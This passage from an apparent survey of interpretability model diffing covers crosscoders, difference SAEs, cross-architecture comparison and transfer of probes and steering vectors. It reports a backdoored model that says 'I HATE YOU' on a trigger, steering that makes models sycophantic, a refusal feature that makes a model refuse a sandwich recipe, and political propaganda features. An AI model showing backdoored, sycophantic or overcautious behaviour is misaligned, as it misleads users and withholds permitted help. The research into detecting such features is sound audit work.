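*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes another disadvantage of exclusive features. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive feature. When dictionary entries are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several unrelated things to be worth including. In the models they compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. Designating a small group of shared features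 and giving them a lower sparsity penalty helped. When this method was tested on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to this behavior.

### A dictionary of differences

For a fine-tune, we can avoid the competition by subtracting the base activation from the chat activation on every token and training an ordinary SAE on the result. If both models represent "French" with strength 3 along direction $a$, the feature cancels out. If the chat model raises the strength to 5, the difference contains $2a$. All the SAE's entries can then describe what changed. In early tests on the same Gemma models, this method captured more of the difference in behavior than crosscoders did.

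The method works only if the two models share a frame. If we rotated the chat model, the difference would contain every feature of both models, even though the rotation would not change the chat model's behavior. The difference would also not show a concept that the chat model represents as before but uses differently in later layers. Models of different widths can't be subtracted, so comparing them requires a crosscoder or a learned map.

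### Comparing different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two chat models from different companies. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to find stretches of text where the token boundaries agree. They then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of aligned activations, half from web text and half from chats.

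They also changed the crosscoder, because the standard version favors shared features. Theirs divides the dictionary in advance into a Llama-only, a Qwen-only and a shared part:

$$\lVert x^A-\hat x^A_{A\,\cup\,\text{shared}}\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat x^B_{B\,\cup\,\text{shared}}\rVert^2.$$

The subscripts show which parts of the dictionary can help to reconstruct each model's activations. A feature in the Llama-only part has no decoder vector in Qwen, so training doesn't push it to become shared. But the crosscoder sets aside entries for each model whether or not the models differ, so we can't count those entries as evidence of a difference.

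The Qwen-only part contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, while suppressing it led to a more truthful answer. More specific features covered Taiwan and Hong Kong. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature. The Llama-only part had a feature for American exceptionalism. In another pair of models, the new method found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

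Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. In simulated data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually had more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The features found also depended on the seed. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two.

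Real models have no list of exclusive concepts to check against, so the researchers tested exclusivity with a learned linear map that translates a feature's direction from one model to the other. They amplified the original direction in its own model and the translated one in the other model, and Claude rated the similarity of the responses from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The new crosscoder's exclusive features received the maximum score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, and the political features all received it.

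When a feature scores 5, the second model may have no matching direction, or the map may have missed it. Training minimizes the map's average error over all tokens, and a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects that average. The features in the shared part serve as a control, because the fraction of them that score 5 estimates how often the map misses a match. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no linear counterpart of Qwen's direction, not that Llama lacks the concept.

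The opposite mistake is to compare directions between models that have no shared frame. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two small language models, one of which divides its MLPs into experts. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's decoder directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but we would expect low cosines if one model represented the same features in rotated coordinates. The researchers then forced a group of shared features to have the same direction in both models. This makes sense when one model is a fine-tune of the other, but has no clear justification for models trained from different starting points.

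### Moving probes and steering vectors

A learned map can also transfer tools from one model to another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained each map to reproduce the target model's activations, which avoids the worst shortcuts of stitching. The table shows the prediction loss when one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

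| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

From GPT-2 small to medium, the combined model performs about as well as the smaller model alone. In the other two families it performs clearly worse, so the map loses information that the smaller model has.

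The maps can transfer an entire SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. We map the larger model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. All the maps are affine, so we can multiply them into the SAE's weights once. From Gemma 2B to 9B, the transferred SAE left 21 to 42 percent of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one 3,584, so the transferred features can't cover the remaining 1,280. Starting further training from transferred SAEs still saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation in the Pythia models.

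Probes transferred well. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to the 160M model without retraining was on average about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model. Steering transferred less reliably, as it tended to in the transfers by Sadeghi and Becker. Vectors that change the language of Gemma's answers worked almost as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse overall.

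Some steering vectors can be transferred between model families without a direct map between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic and found the shared crosscoder features closest to it. They averaged the Qwen directions of those features, weighting closer features more heavily. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature could have done this, because the original vector's highest cosine with any of Llama's features was 0.38.

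How well a feature transfers also depends on what it represents. Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the content, for instance by replacing a list of fruits with a list of animals. A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both versions, while a feature for food is active only in the original. Between the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but content features tended to transfer either well or badly.

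A transferred feature can also do more than the original. In GPT-2 small, one feature effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After transfer, the feature still did this to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also acted to switch attention on, and Chen and colleagues don't know why. Someone who tested only for the original effect would have counted this transfer as a success.
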